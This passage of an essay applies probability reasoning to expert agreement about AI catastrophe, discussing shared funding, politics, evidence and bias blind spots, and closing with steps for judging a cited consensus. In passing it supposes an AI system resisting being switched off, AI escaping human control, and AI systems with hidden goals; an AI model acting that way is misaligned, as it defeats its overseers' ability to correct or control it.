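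The calculation also applies outside politics. Many other things can act like the tinted window that misled both witnesses to the car accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts, methods and an uncomfortably hot room. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. The weather would still affect those jurors' votes even if a secret ballot stopped them from copying each other.

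AI researchers may share a funder, an employer, a teacher or a group of friends, and any of these can correlate their errors as much as shared politics can. The ten warnings from the two political groups had a ratio of 5.3. If all ten experts also trained at the same place, and that training has a 10 percent chance of fixing everyone's answer in either direction, the ratio falls to about 1.7. Political diversity does little for a group whose members share another source of error.

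Money connects people in both AI camps. Effective altruists have funded much of the research on AI risk. On the other side, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave 25 million dollars to a network of political committees that opposes strict regulation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another 25 million. Campaign donations don't buy research results, so these sums are weak evidence about sceptical scientists. But they are a reason to ask who pays the advocates on each side.

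Unbiased experts can also go wrong together if they share the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that many expert panels work from a single body of evidence. Suppose the published experiments on AI systems have a 90 percent chance of pointing to the right answer. If a thousand people read them perfectly and learn nothing else, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. They would need new experiments to raise it.

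### Agreement among people who are concerned

Shared politics would most undermine the agreement among people worried about AI if a progressive or liberal outlook pushed people only towards seeing danger. The evidence that it does is weak. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, political leaning was a notable predictor of concern about climate change but not of concern about AI. American liberals were no more afraid of extinction than conservatives until after 2023.

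Some confident dismissals also come from liberals and critics of big business. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) tells readers that they do not need to worry about AI going rogue but should worry about the companies that profit from it. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman (2026) writes in the magazine *Liberal Currents* that AI's problems are multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

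So left-wing politics does not reliably push people in one direction, and a reader should treat it as a possible bias either way. A 1 percent chance of such a bias was enough to reduce the ratio from 4,800 to 6.6, but the figure of 4,800 applies only to experts who share no influences, and real experts always share some. If training, friendships and funding already have a 20 percent chance of determining all ten answers, adding a 1 percent chance from politics lowers the ratio only from 1.23 to 1.22. For people who worry about AI, the shared community of forums, funders and employers is probably a better reason to discount their agreement than the way they vote.

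Support from outside the left helps somewhat. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in *The American Conservative*, Day (2026) sided with the left and urged the country not to let polarization prevent careful thought. Steve Bannon and other populists have called for a halt to superintelligence. These examples show that conservatives can be concerned about AI. But few of these people have studied AI systems, and if they learned of the danger from the same researchers, their agreement is not independent evidence.

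Warnings from libertarian researchers are better evidence. The usual proposal for preventing AI catastrophe is state control of private companies, so libertarians have a political reason to hope that the danger is imaginary. When they warn of it anyway, they resemble the five experts whose politics pushed them away from "danger". Alignment researchers score higher than effective altruists on valuing liberty, so a fair number of them may be libertarians. Many libertarian researchers have read the same forums as their left-wing colleagues, though, so their errors may still be connected.

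Warnings from inside the AI companies need a different discount. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that nearly everyone at the leading laboratories saw a decent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant reports that other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that they were worried too. Insiders have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they share much of that evidence and discuss it with the same colleagues, so a dozen of their warnings may be worth only a few independent ones.

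Merchant also repeats the charge that the industry's warnings are advertising, which he calls "doom marketing". That motive could only push people towards saying AI is dangerous, so warnings it prompted would deserve a heavy discount. It is a more plausible motive for a chief executive than for someone who has just resigned, although former employees may still own shares.

### Agreement among sceptics

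Agreement among people who dismiss AI catastrophe may not deserve a high ratio, even though they also come from opposing political groups, because they may agree only on the conclusion. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a debate among many perspectives rather than two sides. In the most familiar story of AI catastrophe, AI becomes far more capable than people, and people then lose control of it. Someone can dismiss the danger by rejecting either claim.

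In Gage's summary, Andreessen's faction believes that AI means abundance. Its members expect AI to be extremely powerful but think people will stay in charge. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats the claim that companies are about to create superintelligence as "speculative hype". She therefore rejects the expectation behind these investors' hopes. If she is right, AI may never be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe or produce the promised abundance.

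Suppose a libertarian sceptic thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI will become far more capable than people, but only a 5 percent chance that people would then lose control. A progressive sceptic puts the first chance at 5 percent and the second at 90 percent. They disagree about both probabilities, yet both put the chance of catastrophe at 4.5 percent (0.9 × 0.05).

The two sceptics' agreement that the risk is small is not independent confirmation, even though their politics are opposite, because they disagree completely about both claims. If a reader finds them equally credible and averages their answers to each question, the chance of powerful AI is 47.5 percent, and so is the chance of losing control of it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.475 × 0.475, or about 23 percent, five times what either sceptic believes. A reader who is sure that one of them is right about everything,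 but doesn't know which one, should still say 4.5 percent. But their disagreement is a reason to doubt that either is right about everything.

Other sceptics, such as Andreessen and Merchant, do reject the claim that AI will turn on people by itself. Andreessen wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and Merchant says that AI systems have done harm because people programmed and directed them to. Andreessen invests in AI companies and Merchant campaigns against them, so neither a shared ideology nor a shared financial interest explains their agreement. Merchant also suggests that fear of extinction may help the movement against big technology companies. He therefore rejects an argument that could help his own side, which makes his opinion a little more credible.

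This agreement does cross political lines, but it is strong evidence only if the people who agree are good judges of the question. The calculation assumed experts who are right 70 percent of the time. A commentator who is right half the time has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and ten such commentators, even if independent, have a combined ratio of 1. Andreessen is an investor and Merchant is a journalist, so their independence adds little unless they have some skill at predicting how AI systems will behave. The same is true of Bannon and Day on the other side.

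Sceptical AI researchers would be a better source of evidence. Many of them seem to see AI as a tool that its users control, an assumption that could mislead both libertarians and progressives. Nobody has surveyed their politics properly, so readers have no good basis for giving their agreement more weight for political diversity or less for uniformity.

### Whether this is an ad hominem argument

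"Most experts agree" is a request to trust the experts, so anything that affects their reliability is relevant. One objection to this approach is that it judges people by their politics instead of by what they say. The philosopher David Hitchcock answers this well in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*. The supposed fallacy is an irrelevant attack on the person who is arguing, but someone who answers an appeal to authority by questioning the expert's credibility is attacking the expert, not the person who made the appeal.

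A reader can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. If a researcher publishes an experiment in which an AI system resists being switched off, other people can check the method and repeat it, and the researcher's voting record makes no difference to what they find. The discount therefore applies only to the number of people who agree, and a reader who can follow the arguments should judge them without it.

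The discount also never turns agreement into evidence for the opposite view. Every ratio in the table is above 1, however strong the political influence. At most, the discount returns readers to what they believed before hearing from the experts. Even if everyone warning about AI were progressive, that would not be evidence that AI is safe.

These rules are hard to follow. Yap warns in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who decides not to take a libertarian's word about AI may then find the libertarian's arguments weaker too, without noticing why. It helps to read the argument before finding out who wrote it.

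A reader also needs a reason to call an expert biased other than thinking the expert is wrong. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, rejects the argument that opponents must be biased because they are wrong, since it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them. He discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten and turns out to be Aksel's father. The relationship is a good reason to doubt the man's judgment because it does not depend on who played better.

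Ballantyne notes that the father's opinion may deserve more trust if he is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. So to discount someone's opinion as biased, a reader needs evidence that something tends to bias judgments on the question, evidence that it applies to this person, and no sign of anything that counteracts it. An AI expert could counteract a political bias by saying in advance what evidence would change their mind, or by publishing results that embarrass their own side.

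### Discounting only the other side

Discounting unevenly can mislead a reader more than not discounting at all. Suppose ten experts say "danger" and ten equally good experts say "no danger". A reader who gives both groups a 20 percent chance of a shared bias gets a ratio of 1.2 for each, and the two cancel out, leaving even odds. But a reader who discounts only the sceptics weighs the worried experts' full ratio of 4,800 against the sceptics' 1.2, and gets odds of about 3,900 to 1 in favour of danger. A reader who discounts only the worried experts gets the same odds against it from the same evidence.

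People are prone to this mistake because they notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. Ballantyne reviews research on this "bias blind spot". People judge others by their behavior but check themselves for bias by looking inward, which usually doesn't reveal it. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq saw more self-interest in it than students who agreed.

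Trying harder to feel impartial does not solve the problem. Ballantyne compares relying on that feeling to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning while it still seems clear to the pilot. The pilot needs an oxygen detector, because rechecking the calculations would rely on the same impaired brain. The equivalent for readers is a rule chosen before they know whom it will hurt. They could decide how much to discount a group with a certain funder and political makeup, and only then find out what the group believes about AI.

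Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, points out that anyone can invent a bias to explain away any opinion. People might support a colony on the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose one because they dislike new technology. Either side of the AI debate can just as easily say that people fear AI because of films about killer robots, or that they dismiss the risk because they want life to go on as normal.

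Alexander thinks it is fair to mention someone's bias if this gives surprising information, if there is a way to quantify the bias, or if there is a less biased source to turn to. The political leanings of alignment researchers partly meet the second condition, since about 55 percent of those in one survey called themselves progressive, but that figure doesn't measure how much their politics affect their judgment. They don't meet the third, because there is no evidence that expert sceptics are less biased. Alexander also notes that the people most involved in an issue may be both the most biased and the best informed. A scientist who studies AI risk for a living benefits when others take it seriously, but also knows more about it than most critics do.

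He finds bias arguments most useful when people apply them to themselves. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were unpleasant, so he looks for good communist arguments to read. A progressive who dismisses AI catastrophe could likewise read a libertarian who dismisses it for a different reason, and then a progressive who takes it seriously.

### Judging a cited consensus

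A reader who meets the claim that experts agree about AI can take these steps:

1. **Find out exactly what they agree on.** *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 percent, and "dangerous capabilities" got 21.6 percent. Random choices would have given each area 12.5 percent. These experts may all think that AI is risky, but they did not agree on the main risk, and the question was not about extinction.
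2. **Count only people who judged for themselves.** Leave out those who repeat what others told them, and give little weight to anyone with no skill at the question.
3. **List what the rest have in common.** Include funders, employers, training, friends and evidence as well as politics. For each, ask whether it could have led them to this answer even if the answer were false, and in which direction it pushes.
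4. **Look for people who had a reason to say the opposite.** One libertarian who wants strict controls on AI companies, or one campaigner against those companies who thinks their products are safe from going rogue, may be worth several people who said what their side expected.
5. **Do the same for the other camp.** Use the same discount for the same kind of connection before comparing the two.
6. **Move back towards the starting point, not past it.** If little of the agreement survives, its absence is no evidence that the experts are wrong.

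The third step is usually the hardest, because outsiders seldom know who taught or funded whom. Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus help here, because a shared outlook alone cannot easily explain why different methods produce the same result. If interpretability researchers, who study the inside of AI systems, and people who test the systems' behaviour both find signs of hidden goals, a common political bias could explain the agreement only if it affected two quite different kinds of work. A reader who cannot find out whether different methods support the agreement should assume some connection between the experts, and should not treat a long list of names as much stronger evidence than a short one.
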